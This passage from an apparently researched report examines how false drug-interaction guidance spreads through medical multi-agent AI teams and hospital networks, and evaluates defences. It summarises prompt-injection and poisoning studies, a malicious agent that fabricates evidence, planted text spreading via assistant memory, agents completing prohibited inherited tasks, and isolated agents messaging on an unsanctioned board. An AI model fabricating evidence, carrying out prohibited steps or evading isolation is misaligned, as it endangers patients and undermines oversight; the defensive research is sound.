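The instructions for this check may explain some of the difference. The model had to judge the medical content as if it had no stated source, so a claim of expert consensus should not have counted in its favour. It had no such instruction when it answered the exam question.

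The researchers turned this check into a defence that runs after the team has given its first answer. Suppose a record states that a patient takes warfarin, had an INR of 2.4 last week and has pain when urinating. It also contains a false note that specialists consider co-trimoxazole safe with warfarin, and the team recommends co-trimoxazole. A small model labels each sentence in the record as either a finding about the patient, such as the INR result, or a clinical judgment, such as the false note. A larger model then looks for any judgment that supports the team's answer. If it finds one, it checks every judgment against the findings and its own medical knowledge, without seeing the team's answer. The software deletes the judgments that fail, and the team decides again.

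On MedQA, this defence reduced the attacks' success rate to between 3.7% and 7.4%, depending on the system. Accuracy on cases with no false passage changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The best of the seven existing defences the researchers tried uses a language model to find and remove injected text, and it left success rates of 9.9% to 23.9%. The filter PromptGuard 2 stopped every command of both kinds but none of the persuasive passages.

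The defence was much less effective when the researchers did not separate findings from judgments. The checking model then read the false note along with everything else, so the note could serve as evidence for its own claim. Without the separation, the expert-consensus passage succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases, compared with 10% under the full defence.

The defence costs about $2 per 1,000 records, which a hospital could easily afford, but its weaknesses are a bigger obstacle. It does not check the findings, which include the patient's history, so it would miss a false statement that the patient had stopped taking warfarin. It is also much less effective against an attacker who can try repeatedly. On 100 questions, an attacking model that could rewrite its passage up to five times after seeing the answer succeeded 27% to 35% of the time with the defence, compared with 54% to 84% without it.

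The defence can also delete true information. When the researchers added a correct consensus note to the MedQA cases, the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen rose from 89% to 98%, but only to 93% with the defence on. On the hardest questions from *MedMisBench*, true notes raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, but only to 52% with the defence on. The checking model keeps only judgments it can confirm, so it would be especially likely to reject a correct database entry about an obscure drug pair, where the entry would be particularly useful.

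### One malicious agent among five

If the record is sound and only one agent is corrupt, the other agents can disagree with the corrupt one. *MedSentry* (Chen, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with teams of five GPT-4o agents. Physicians and language models together prepared 5,000 harmful medical requests on subjects such as medication misuse and medical fraud. The researchers then replaced one agent in each team with a malicious one, which invented citations, fabricated evidence and falsely claimed that other professionals agreed with it.

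The study compared four communication layouts. In a centralised team, the agents report to a leader that gives the verdict. In a decentralised team, they exchange messages with no leader. A layered team passes its work along a chain to a final agent that summarises it. In a shared-pool team, every agent reads from and writes to a common store of messages. Another language model scored the result from 0 to 90 against the American Medical Association's ethical principles, with higher scores for safer answers.

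The figures below average two scores, one for the first 100 tokens of each answer and one for the whole answer.

| Layout | No malicious agent | One malicious agent | After isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 75.9 | 72.2 | 74.8 |
| Decentralised | 82.3 | 80.2 | 81.6 |
| Layered | 78.1 | 75.0 | 76.1 |
| Shared pool | 76.0 | 69.1 | 74.2 |

(The paper prints 76.0 for the shared pool after isolation, but its own percentages give 74.2.)

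Decentralised teams lost the fewest points when attacked, and shared-pool teams lost the most. But their scores also differed before any attack, and a decentralised team with a malicious agent still scored higher than a shared-pool team without one. It is hard to tell from the scores how much danger patients would face, because the scoring model rated ethics and did not check whether a diagnosis or dose was right. A seven-point loss could mean a seriously harmful answer in a few cases or slightly worse wording in many.

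Longer discussion gave the malicious agent more influence in some layouts. In centralised teams, the score for the first 100 tokens dropped by 6.0% after one round and by 17.2% after three. In decentralised teams, the drop stayed at around 2% to 3%. Adding non-malicious agents reduced the drop in the shared-pool layout from 13.2% with three agents to 8.8% with six.

To remove the malicious agent, Chen and colleagues added an enforcement agent that gives the others a ten-item personality test, based on psychological scales for traits such as manipulativeness. An agent that scores above 60 goes on a watch list. If its messages then contain a danger sign, such as fabricated data, the enforcement agent isolates it in a way that depends on the team's layout. In a shared pool, for example, it stops the flagged agent from writing and deletes what that agent has already written, while in a centralised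 team it blocks the agent's messages to the leader.

Isolation restored a good part of the lost score in most layouts. It might do little in the OWASP scenario, though, because the pharmacy agent there faithfully reports what the database contains and would probably pass a test for manipulativeness.

### How the layout affects spread

An honest mistake can also spread through a whole team. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied six widely used frameworks for building agent teams, on tasks outside medicine. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source and counted how many agents then relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually did, even in teams that included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent.

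How fast the notice spread depended on how the agents were connected. In a chain, it passed from one agent to the next. In a star, where a central agent directs the others, it reached most of the team as soon as the central agent accepted it. In a mesh, where agents broadcast to each other, it had reached almost every agent by the third message.

Xie and colleagues model the process much like the spread of an infection. In each round, an agent that has adopted a claim has a probability β of passing it on to any agent that reads its output. An agent that reads the output of *k* such agents adopts the claim with probability 1 − (1 − β)^*k*. They estimated β at 0.37 for decentralised teams, so one agent would convince another 37% of the time, and three would do so 75% of the time. The formula treats each of the three as a separate chance of persuasion, even if they all got the claim from the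 same place.

Agents can also drop a claim, with a probability δ in each round. A claim held by only a few agents tends to grow if

β × ρ > δ,

where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. For five agents who all read each other's output, ρ is 4. With the estimates for decentralised teams (β of 0.37 and δ of 0.025), the left side would be 1.48, about 60 times the right. In other words, these agents accepted claims from each other far more readily than they abandoned them. Xie and colleagues regard the condition as a rough guide and not as a calibrated prediction of risk, and other tasks or models could produce quite different estimates.

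The spread also depended heavily on where the claim entered the team. In two star-shaped frameworks, a claim that started with the central agent reached everyone, but one that started with a worker infected only 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because the central agent usually did not pass it on.

The wording of the false claim mattered at least as much as the layout. When the researchers stated the claim plainly, it rarely affected the team's final result. When they presented it as company policy or as something an administrator had verified, it corrupted 85% to 100% of results in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in CrewAI. A hospital equivalent might be a note that the pharmacy committee has approved the new rating for warfarin and co-trimoxazole.

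One defence splits every message into single claims and compares each with a record of confirmed claims. It lets through claims that match the record and sends those that contradict it back to the agent for rewriting. If a claim neither matches nor contradicts the record, the strictest version consults a knowledge base, while the fastest version only marks the claim as uncertain. The fastest version kept the falsehood out of the final result in 89% of runs and the strictest in 94%, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. The strictest version used 2.7 times as many tokens as the fastest and took an average of 218 seconds per successful run.

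The defence depended on blocking or returning messages. When the researchers removed that step but kept the detection, only 3% of runs stayed free of the falsehood, about the same as with no defence. But stopping too much left many runs without a usable result. A rival method that checked whole messages kept the falsehood out of 79% of runs, but only 11% of runs produced a result that was both usable and free of it.

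If the knowledge base took its facts from the corrupted interaction database, this defence could even block an agent that correctly contradicted the false severity rating.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) also found that dense connections help errors spread. Six agents, built on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, discussed general-knowledge questions for five rounds under attack. The share of false claims in their answers was 9.1% when the agents were connected in a ring, 12.6% when every agent was connected to every other and 13.9% when a few hub agents had most of the connections. Without an attack, the share fell slightly over the discussion.

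The most harmful attack in that study corrupted the checker that verified claims for the whole team. The share of false claims rose to 16.4%, compared with 12.8% when one ordinary agent planted them. This fits the idea that a corrupted shared source is more dangerous than a single malicious agent. But two malicious agents working together led to a lower share of false claims (9.7%) than one working alone, which is odd, and the paper is a preprint by a single author, so the exact ranking deserves some caution.

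### Wrong majorities without an attacker

Teams can also adopt a wrong answer during discussion, or fail to correct one. *MedAgentAudit* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) recorded 3,600 discussions by six medical agent systems, including MDAgents and MedAgents, with no attacker. The agents in each system mostly ran on the same model.

When the right answer won, discussion usually had little to do with it. In 68.6% of the successful cases, all the agents were right from the start. An AI auditor also sorted the cases by how opinions changed. It reported that a correct minority gave way to a wrong majority in 24% to 38% of cases, depending on the system. A correct minority persuaded a wrong majority in only 0.4% to 2.3%. (The text of the paper puts this at around 10%, which does not match its table.)

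The first of those figures may be too high. On the hardest exam, the auditor put 75% to 82% of cases in that category for five of the systems, and those systems answered 73% to 83% of the questions wrongly. The category therefore seems very close to a count of wrong answers, and it probably includes cases in which no agent started with the right answer. Two human annotators, who classified the failures separately, attributed more of them to gaps in knowledge that all the agents shared (19.7%) than to a majority that silenced a correct minority (5.9%).

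Teams also lost information when one agent summarised the discussion for the rest. Depending on the system, the final conclusion omitted 11% to 63% of the facts the auditor considered essential. For example, a summary could recommend co-trimoxazole but leave out the precautions that made it acceptable with warfarin. Another agent reading that summary would receive a dangerous recommendation that no team member had made.

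The share of important contradictions that a team left unaddressed fell from 66% after the first round of discussion to 31% after the third. But with more discussion, the systems also became more likely to go with the majority when a minority had the better argument. A language model judged the quality of the arguments, so these rates are approximate.

An outside suggestion can also mislead the agents. In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) simulated consultations in which a doctor agent questioned a patient agent and could then consult a specialist agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1. The researchers inserted a suggestion when the doctor agent's working diagnosis was changing most. The paper calls these suggestions human interventions, but a scripted AI agent that knew the correct diagnosis wrote them.

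In the main comparison, the doctor agent's accuracy was 50% with no suggestion, 56% with a correct hint, 60% with a correct hint and reasons, and 48% with a wrong hint. A wrong hint had a larger effect in a set of 25 cases where the diagnosis had been unstable both with the patient and with the specialist. In those cases, a wrong hint during the patient interview reduced accuracy from 60% to 32%. The size of this effect is very uncertain because the difference is only seven cases and the baseline changed a lot between experiments.

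After wrong hints, the doctor agent ordered more tests and disagreed with the specialist more often. In one case, the hint suggested viral encephalitis, an infection of the brain. The doctor agent considered it but kept returning to the patient's long use of haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug, and the dangerous reaction it can cause. Correct hints also had a drawback, because the doctor agent tended to settle on a diagnosis sooner and sometimes skipped the specialist. A pharmacist who joined such a discussion could correct its errors, but could also make them worse if working from the same false drug data.

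### A corrupt colleague or a corrupt record

These findings seem to conflict. In *MedSentry*, decentralised teams were the hardest to corrupt. But in Xie and colleagues' experiments, teams whose agents broadcast to each other accepted the false notice almost immediately, and Jamshidi also found that fully connected teams did worse than teams connected in a ring.

The tests differed in what the other agents already knew. *MedSentry* used harmful requests reworded to hide their intent. Teams without a malicious agent still scored about 76 to 82 out of 90, so sound agents could apparently handle most of these requests safely. When one of the five agents was malicious, the other four therefore probably had grounds to object, and a layout that let them all speak may have given them an advantage. In the test with the outdated notice about a data source, the agents had nothing to compare the notice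 with, so more connections just meant that more of them received it sooner.

Sound agents can outvote a corrupt one if they detect the false claim. When the shared record is corrupt, every agent starts from the same false information, and voting adds no new information. In tests by Sakib and colleagues, Qwen teams still kept most of their correct answers, but a single agent kept nearly as many, so the protection came mainly from the model's own medical knowledge. A team would have a larger advantage if its members used different models and sources.

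Each agent in OWASP's scenario acts on what the previous one reports, so the team would not vote. If only the pharmacy agent reads the corrupted entry, the planning agent could still object to a false rating for a well-known pair. But it would have no more reason to doubt a false rating for an obscure pair than the agents had to doubt the notice about the data source. If a hospital added four reviewing agents that queried the same database, they would probably all approve the change, and anyone who later read the log would see five agents in agreement.

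These experiments used exam questions, written requests and simulated consultations or office tasks, and none involved a working hospital. Most of the models were less capable than the best available in late 2026. An exam question also has a short case description and a fixed list of answers, and the false passage in MedQA always came at the end. In a real record with hundreds of notes, one false line might influence the agents less, but it would also be harder to find.

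## How wrong guidance passes from one hospital to others

If one hospital's team of agents accepts a false rating for warfarin and co-trimoxazole, the error at first affects only that hospital. It could reach others through shared-source spread, when they all load the same bad release, or through relay spread, when one hospital's agent adopts the error and sends it on. Shared-source spread has already happened with ordinary software, such as the QRISK2 calculator. There is much less evidence for relay spread between hospital agents, and it comes mainly from simulations, small experiments and proposals.

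### One supplier, many hospitals

In shared-source spread, someone changes the database supplier's entry for the two drugs, by mistake or on purpose. Each hospital loads the supplier's next release. Each hospital's agent then reads the same false rating and may rewrite the local protocol, even if the hospitals never contact each other.

Three companies supplied the record systems in about 80% of acute care hospitals in the United States in 2025, according to TechTarget's *Health systems delay EHR purchases amid uncertainty, rising AI investment*. Epic had 43.7%, Oracle Health 21.9% and MEDITECH 14.7%. Epic's share of hospital beds was higher, at 56.9%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*. A fault in one company's record software could therefore reach many hospitals. The figures are a weaker guide to how far an error in drug data could spread,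 because hospitals with different record systems can buy the same drug database.

Hospitals also set up the same database very differently. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* examined 358 US hospitals that used one database, Medi-Span, between 2017 and 2019. Staff entered unsafe orders for made-up patients and recorded which ones triggered a correct warning. With every alert switched on, the database itself scored 94%. The hospitals averaged 65.7% in 2018, and individual scores ranged from 24.2% to 100%. The choice of record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation, so the paper attributes the differences mainly to how hospitals configured the database. (Two of its five authors work for the company that sells Medi-Span, which would prefer that explanation.)

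A bad release could therefore reach all 358 hospitals but affect them differently. If a hospital had already switched off the warning for warfarin and co-trimoxazole, its doctors would see no change when the supplier marked the pair as harmless. But local settings mostly control which alerts doctors see. An agent that queries the database directly might read the false rating at every hospital, whatever the settings.

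Hospitals that buy drug data from different suppliers may still rent agents built on the same language model, which could generate the same false claim at each hospital. Errors could also spread through the companies that host agents, because each serves many customers. SC Media's account of the OWASP list mentions spread between "tenants", the separate customers of one cloud service, as a symptom of cascading failure. If a configuration mistake let two hospitals' agents read the same stored notes, an error at one hospital could reach the other without either sending anything.

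### From one hospital's agent to the next

Relay spread takes more steps. Hospital A's planning agent deletes the warfarin line from its protocol for urinary infections, and its care-coordination agent sends the new version to hospital B. To adopt it, B's agent has to match A's drug names and order codes to B's, decide that the protocol suits B's patients, and have permission to change B's order set. If B's agent adopts the protocol but doesn't send it on, the relay ends at B.

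Athni (2026), in *Emerging Risks of AI-to-AI Interactions in Health Care*, describes a similar sequence within one emergency department. An agent that reads X-rays for broken bones labels a complex fracture as simple. Two other agents, which assign rooms and help with triage, accept the label and act on it. Athni argues that the first model in such a network has too much influence, and that a single injected instruction could affect every agent that depends on that model. As a safeguard, Athni suggests that a radiologist check the first agent's classification.

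The article is a commentary, and its real-world example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026. Agents there repeated and amplified misleading posts, but Athni acknowledges critics' view that people had prompted many of the most sensational discussions. So Moltbook is weak evidence about medical agents. The fracture example is more useful because it doesn't depend on an attacker. It also shows why errors would be harder to check between hospitals. A radiologist in the same department can look at the X-ray again, but hospital B may receive a finished protocol without the database entry it was based on.

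Designs for hospital agents include some checks. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) describes agents that exchange messages under a central coordinating program, and industry examples in which "critic" agents compare the output with source data before a clinician sees it. A critic at hospital A could check the protocol against A's database, which contains the error. A critic at hospital B could catch the error if B's database were correct and the critic checked the protocol against it, instead of only confirming that the message matched what A had sent.

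Agents may also accept inherited work that they would not have produced themselves. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in 20 scenarios with four model set-ups. On ordinary tasks, the agents carried out a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of cases. When they took over a half-finished task whose next step was the prohibited action, the figure rose to between 40% and 95%, 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when a user asked for the action directly. An agent at hospital B might similarly accept a finished protocol that lacks the warfarin line, even if it would never have deleted the line itself. The comparison is loose because the researchers used a modified model to create the half-finished tasks, and each test covered a single handover.

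Agents can also relay information through connections that nobody planned. Outside medicine, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

### Guidance inside a patient's record

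When a patient moves between hospitals, the record can carry guidance along with the facts. Suppose hospital A's agent drafts a discharge letter and explains the choice of co-trimoxazole by wrongly stating that it is compatible with warfarin. Hospital B's agent reads the letter when the patient arrives. At first the error concerns only that patient. It becomes guidance for others if hospital B's agent saves the sentence as a general lesson and uses it when drafting the next patient's letter, which may go to hospital C.

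*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated a similar spread among personal assistants in several settings, including healthcare operations. Each assistant had private memory and could not contact the others, but their users exchanged ordinary documents. The researchers planted hostile text in one document and tracked it as assistants stored it in memory and reproduced it in documents that other assistants later read. In the larger simulations, the text reached 60% to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, through chains of up to eight handovers.

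Accidental errors would probably spread less easily than the text the researchers had optimised for assistants to copy. In the main experiments, an outside service controlled by the attacker also restored that text as it travelled. Without the service, the assistants shortened or paraphrased the text, and it degraded with each handover. An error such as "compatible with warfarin" is short enough to survive a good deal of summarising, but it contains no instruction to repeat it, so it would spread mainly when another patient needed the same two drugs.

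### Proposals to share what agents learn

Medical agents can already reuse experience within one system. In *EMR* (2026), agents that act as different hospital departments receive relevant past experience with each new question. *Beyond Federated Learning* (Li, Funk and Saeed, 2026) proposes that agents at different hospitals exchange such lessons, but it reports no experiment.

In this design, each hospital's agent records what it observed, how it reasoned, which tools it used and what happened afterwards. The full record stays at the hospital. A filter picks out the experiences that seem most valuable, such as those that were new or corrected an error. Software then translates them into standard clinical terms, removes details that identify the patient or hospital, and adds the result to a shared collection. Other agents search the collection for lessons that fit their own patients. They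 can read a lesson before answering a question, or their developers can use it to retrain the model.

The potential benefit is clearest for rare diseases. Li and colleagues imagine 15 academic hospitals that each see only a few patients with hereditary transthyretin amyloidosis, in which an abnormal protein builds up in the heart and nerves. An agent at one hospital learns that unexplained thickening of the heart muscle with carpal tunnel syndrome can be a sign of the disease, and that a particular scan can help confirm it. An agent at another hospital could then suggest the scan to a patient whose doctors have never seen a case.

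Federated learning, the established alternative to sharing written lessons, combines numerical updates from models trained at different hospitals. Written lessons have a safety advantage because a pharmacist could read a false one about warfarin and object to it, whereas nobody could find the same mistake by reading model weights.

Li and colleagues warn that their own idea could corrupt knowledge across the whole network if an agent invents a finding, builds a coherent line of reasoning on it, and that reasoning enters the shared collection. Agents built on similar models may also invent similar findings, which undermines the usual methods for tolerating faulty members of a network, because those methods assume that members fail independently. The proposed remedies include checks by several agents, comparison with established medical knowledge, and expert boards that periodically review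 the lessons.

The filter relies partly on outcomes, which may take weeks or months to appear and could be misleading for drug interactions. If, for illustration, one in 50 patients who take warfarin and co-trimoxazole without precautions has a serious bleed, an agent that followed 20 such patients would have about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing no serious bleeds. It could then record the combination as a success.

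Other hospitals could then appear to confirm the lesson. Hospital B's agent reads it, treats 20 of its own patients with the combination, sees no bleeds and contributes a second lesson. The collection now contains two reports in favour of the combination, although B would never have tried it without A's. An expert board would need to know that B's lesson came from A's, but the step that removes hospital details might delete that information.

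Li and colleagues recommend starting with standardised tasks, including medication interaction checking. That makes sense for testing, since a pharmacist can compare the answers with a reference. But medication interaction checking is also the task that goes wrong in OWASP's scenario, so the expert review should come before any lesson is shared, not periodically afterwards.

With the shared collection, an error could start at any participating hospital, as in a relay, and then become available to all the others at once, as with a supplier's database.

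### Two worked examples

The numbers in both examples are illustrations, not estimates of what would happen in real hospitals.

For a shared source, suppose 40 hospitals load the false rating and each has five affected orders a day, meaning orders that should have triggered a warning but did not. If somebody finds the error after ten days, the total is

40 × 5 × 10 = 2,000 orders.

Most of those patients would probably be unharmed, because people have a fair chance of catching this particular interaction. But ten days is optimistic, given that the VA fault lasted 29 months. If one hospital noticed the error immediately and corrected only its own copy, it would prevent 50 of the 2,000 affected orders. If it told the supplier, and the supplier corrected the copies at all 40 hospitals after two days, the number of affected orders would fall to 400.

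For a relay, suppose one hospital adopts the false protocol and passes it to four others, and half of them adopt it. Each adoption then causes two more on average. If every new adopter also passes the protocol to four hospitals, the expected total after five rounds, including the first hospital, is

1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 hospitals.

This requires a network large enough for the agents to keep reaching hospitals that haven't seen the protocol. It is also an average, and there is a one in 16 chance that all four of the first contacts refuse and the relay stops immediately.

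Now suppose human review stops 60% of the adoptions that would otherwise happen. Each adoption causes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 more. The expected total no longer grows indefinitely, because each round is smaller than the one before:

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 hospitals.

The same calculation gives the threshold. If review stops a share *s* of adoptions, each adoption causes 2 × (1 − *s*) more, which is below 1 only when *s* is more than one half. Wu and colleagues use the same kind of calculation for unsafe behaviour that passes between agents. They multiply the chance that each contact adopts the behaviour by the number of contacts an agent makes before someone corrects or isolates it, so faster correction also lowers the result.

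When hospitals share a source, they get the error from the supplier rather than from each other, so the threshold does not apply. Rejecting the update at one hospital protects that hospital's patients but does not prevent adoptions elsewhere. If review at each hospital stopped 60% of adoptions, 16 of the 40 hospitals would still use the false rating, affecting 800 orders. The table compares the two cases.

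| Share of adoptions that review stops | Shared source: affected orders in ten days | Relay: hospitals after five rounds | Relay: expected total in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 63 | Limited only by the size of the network |
| 40% | 1,200 | About 10 | Limited only by the size of the network |
| 60% | 800 | About 4 | 5 |
| 80% | 400 | About 2 | About 2 |

Going from 40% to 60% cuts the number of affected orders by a third in the shared-source case. In the relay, the same change turns an error that can keep growing into one that usually dies out.

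### How realistic the numbers are

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, gave a false claim to one of six networked agents running on grok-4.3 and counted how many of its direct contacts accepted it. About a third did, whether the agent had two, four or five contacts, so the average number of new adopters rose from 0.67 to 1.33 and then 1.67. With four contacts, review would have to stop more than a quarter of adoptions to bring that average below 1.

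The one-third figure reflects the reliability labels the researchers chose, not a natural rate of persuasion. They labelled the false claim as 80% reliable and each agent's own information as 74% to 90% reliable, and the agents followed the labels in all 420 decisions. Even with five contacts, the claim spread to only a third of the other agents, because those whose own information was labelled more reliable never accepted it. Hospitals with sound databases might similarly refuse a false protocol however many times they receive it, and the protocol would stop spreading once it had reached all the vulnerable hospitals.

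Reducing connections between agents could slow the spread of wrong guidance, but it could also make the agents less accurate. Niu and colleagues calculated that if 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, independently, each one needs to consult at least 16 others to reach 90% accuracy by majority vote. Under their assumptions about how often agents communicate, a false claim that a third of contacts accept would die out in an evenly connected network with 16 to 24 contacts per agent. If two thirds accept it, no network has enough connections to reach 90% accuracy and few enough for the claim to die out. Hospitals that share guidance would face the same trade-off, although their errors are unlikely to be independent.

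Differences between hospitals should slow the spread of wrong guidance. For example, American hospitals list co-trimoxazole as trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, and an agent that can't match a drug's name to a local order code can't install a protocol that uses it. Drug references also differ. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* combined the lists in a British, a French and an American reference and found that 78% of the 121,351 interacting pairs appeared in only one of them. Severity ratings vary too, even for drugs like warfarin. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Micromedex rated 60.7% of the interactions as major, compared with 22.4% in Drugs.com and 15.9% in Lexicomp.

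Such differences give hospital B a chance to notice that hospital A's protocol contradicts B's own database. But they also make contradictions common, so an agent that regularly sees the same interaction rated major in one reference and moderate in another may treat a false rating of "harmless" as one more disagreement and follow the newer document.

The most fragile assumption is that reviewers at different hospitals make independent decisions. Suppose review still stops 60% of adoptions on average, but every reviewer consults the same reference. If the reference is right, which happens 60% of the time, they all reject the protocol and it stays at the first hospital. If the reference is wrong, they all let it through and the relay reaches 63 hospitals after five rounds. The expected total is

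0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 63 = 25.8 hospitals,

compared with about four when the reviewers decide independently. Each hospital could measure its own review as 60% effective and have no sign of the difference. The same problem affects the shared-source example. Reviewers who check the false rating against another copy of the same database will approve it at all 40 hospitals.

A shared source could also start many relays at once. If 40 hospitals adopted the false rating from their supplier and each started a relay in which every adoption led to an average of 0.8 more, the expected total would be 200 hospitals, assuming the relays did not overlap. Keeping relays below the threshold would limit each one to an average of five hospitals, but it would not reduce the number of relays the supplier started.

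The relays would probably overlap, because the hospitals that exchange the most information often use the same software. TechTarget reports that organisations choosing Epic frequently mentioned easier data exchange with regional partners. Some small hospitals also join a larger health system's Epic set-up through the Community Connect programme. If the larger system's agent changed an order set that the smaller hospitals also used, the larger system would be acting as their supplier, and they could all receive the change at once.

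## How the spread can be detected, stopped and reversed

Human review does little to protect a network of hospitals if every reviewer relies on the same reference. Hospitals can add different kinds of checks before and after human review, so that one may catch an error that another misses. Suppose a supplier's weekly release changes the rating for the interaction between warfarin and co-trimoxazole from high severity to harmless. A hospital's planning agent reads the new rating and proposes deleting the line about warfarin from the protocol for urinary infections.

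The table breaks this proposal into seven steps and shows how each would handle errors from different sources. The sequence combines existing hospital and software practice with inference, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

| Step | Supplier's honest mistake | Attack | Claim an agent invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source and version** | Misses it | Catches changes made after the supplier signs the release | Catches it if the claim has no source |
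| **Independent database** | Catches it unless both databases contain it | Catches it unless the attacker reaches both | Catches it if the database covers the drug pair |
| **Fixed rules** | Catch it for listed drugs | Catch it for listed drugs, unless the attacker can edit the rules | Catch it for listed drugs |
| **Human approval** | Likely to catch it for a well-known pair | Less likely if the attacker supplies convincing evidence | Less likely if the agent cites a real document |
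| **Limited release** | Can reduce the number of patients affected | Can fail if the attacker waits for the full release | Can reduce the number of patients affected |
| **Monitoring** | Catches a clear change in warnings or orders | May miss it if the attacker picks a rare pair | May catch a rise in warnings if the hospital's own database is sound |
| **Recall** | Removes the copies that records can trace | The same, but the attacker may return | The same, once someone finds the agent that made the claim |

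### Before a person sees the proposal

The first check is on the source of the new rating. A supplier can add a digital signature to each release, a code that no longer matches the file if anyone alters it. The signature would expose a file that an attacker had changed on its way to the hospital, but not an editor's mistake or a malicious entry that was already in the database when the supplier signed the release. The version number can also show that an agent is relying on a guideline that a newer one has replaced.

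In OWASP's list, Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify tampered components as agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04), separate from cascading failures, and give an exploit involving GitHub's MCP connection as an example. A hospital that prepared only for cascading failures could therefore neglect the check that might keep a tampered release out.

The software then looks up the pair in another supplier's database. If that database still rates the combination as dangerous, the proposal stops until somebody explains the difference. Comparing only the ratings that a release has lowered is more practical than comparing every entry, which would produce far too many disagreements because drug references list such different pairs. In their 2022 series on medication routes, Wright and colleagues recommended a similar automatic notice to the hospital's engineers whenever a new drug enters the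 system.

The second database would probably settle the question for warfarin, but it may have no entry for an obscure drug pair, or its editors may have relied on the same mistaken paper.

Fixed rules belong in ordinary software outside the language model, because an agent may disregard an instruction in its prompt. The simplest rule lets the agent read order sets and propose changes but not save them. Another could block the automatic removal of warnings about a short list of dangerous drug pairs, perhaps starting with the lists of high-priority interactions that several countries have already adopted.

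Such a rule would stop the warfarin change whatever its origin, but it wouldn't catch drug pairs missing from the list. It could also stop working without anyone noticing, as the amiodarone reminder did when a drug code changed elsewhere. To catch this, the hospital could place a daily test order of co-trimoxazole for a made-up patient on warfarin and alert an engineer if no warning appears.

### Approval according to the possible harm

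A committee can't examine every changed entry, but the hospital can reserve the committee's time for the changes that could hurt people most. Correcting a spelling mistake might need no approval. A pharmacist could approve a lower rating for a mild interaction, while the full committee would review the deletion of a warfarin precaution from a protocol. The level of approval should depend on how dangerous the drug is, how many patients the change affects and how soon anyone would notice harm.

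Reviewers should also see the old and new ratings, the other database's rating and the original evidence, not just the agent's summary, because doctors in the trials described earlier often accepted wrong advice that came with citations.

Having a second agent approve the change could save time, but that agent may miss errors. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuards*, tested a related arrangement for finding errors in clinical notes. Two agents separately decide whether a note contains an error, and a third settles any disagreement. The best version correctly classified 77.0% of notes, compared with 69.6% for the same language model alone, and identified the faulty sentence in 71.6% of cases.

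That is a real improvement, but the system still misjudges almost a quarter of the notes. It also misses false statements that the first two agents both accept, because the third agent gets involved only when they disagree. For the same reason, a second agent would add little to the warfarin check unless it consulted a different database.

### A limited release

After approval, the hospitals could try the change at a few sites before the rest adopt it. It is important to run this test on the live system, because Wright and colleagues found in 2018 that moving decision support from one computing environment to another repeatedly caused faults.

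In the earlier illustration, a release to 40 hospitals with five affected orders a day exposed 2,000 orders before somebody found the error after ten days. A release to two hospitals would expose only

2 × 5 × 10 = 100 orders.

This 95% reduction depends on the assumption that discovery takes ten days however many hospitals use the new rating. That might be true if a pharmacist audits the change on a fixed date. But if people find the error only because a patient bleeds or a doctor happens to notice something odd, the time to discovery may depend on the number of affected orders.

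Suppose an error is detected only after it has affected 500 orders. A release to 40 hospitals, with 200 affected orders a day, would reach that number in two and a half days. A release to two hospitals, with ten a day, would take 50 days. Both releases expose 500 orders, so the smaller one only slows the spread and its detection.

A trial period that ends too early doesn't help either. If two hospitals use the new rating for 14 days and nobody objects, it will already have affected 140 orders. The other 38 hospitals then adopt it, and the total reaches 500 less than two days later. The lack of objections during the trial might even make people less suspicious.

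The trial hospitals therefore have to look for errors. They could keep the old database running in the background and list each order on which the old and new versions disagree. Warfarin and co-trimoxazole would appear on that list ten times a day, and a pharmacist could question the change on the first morning. A pair of drugs rarely prescribed together might not appear during the trial, so the hospitals should also test the changed ratings with made-up patients.

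### Sudden changes in alert rates

Missing warnings are hard for doctors to notice, but a computer can count how often each warning appears and raise an alarm when that number changes. Wright and colleagues concluded in 2016 that existing methods for preventing and detecting malfunctions were inadequate. Several groups have since tested statistical methods.

Kassakian and colleagues used control charts at the Oregon hospital. A control chart flags counts that depart from the usual variation, such as one more than three standard deviations from the average, or eight in a row on the same side of it. Only 154 of the 226 alerts had a steady enough history to chart. The charts flagged 62 of them, including 18 of the 19 that an expert had already picked out by eye. The sensitivity was therefore 95%, and the positive predictive value was 29% (18 of 62).

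Those figures measure agreement with one expert, not success at finding confirmed faults. The patterns the expert marked as suspicious included many harmless changes, and the researchers did not investigate the charts' other 44 alerts. The paper reports that the charts detected three of the four confirmed malfunctions. For the fourth, the forgotten flu-vaccine reminder, it mentions only visual inspection.

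Monthly or weekly charts can be slow, so Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht, in *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring*, developed a method for daily counts. It first removes the weekly pattern, since hospitals see fewer patients at weekends. It then looks at the last 14 days and asks whether a single average fits them, or whether the average seems to have shifted on some day *c*. The score is

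max over *c* of [log L(shift on day *c*) − log L(no shift)],

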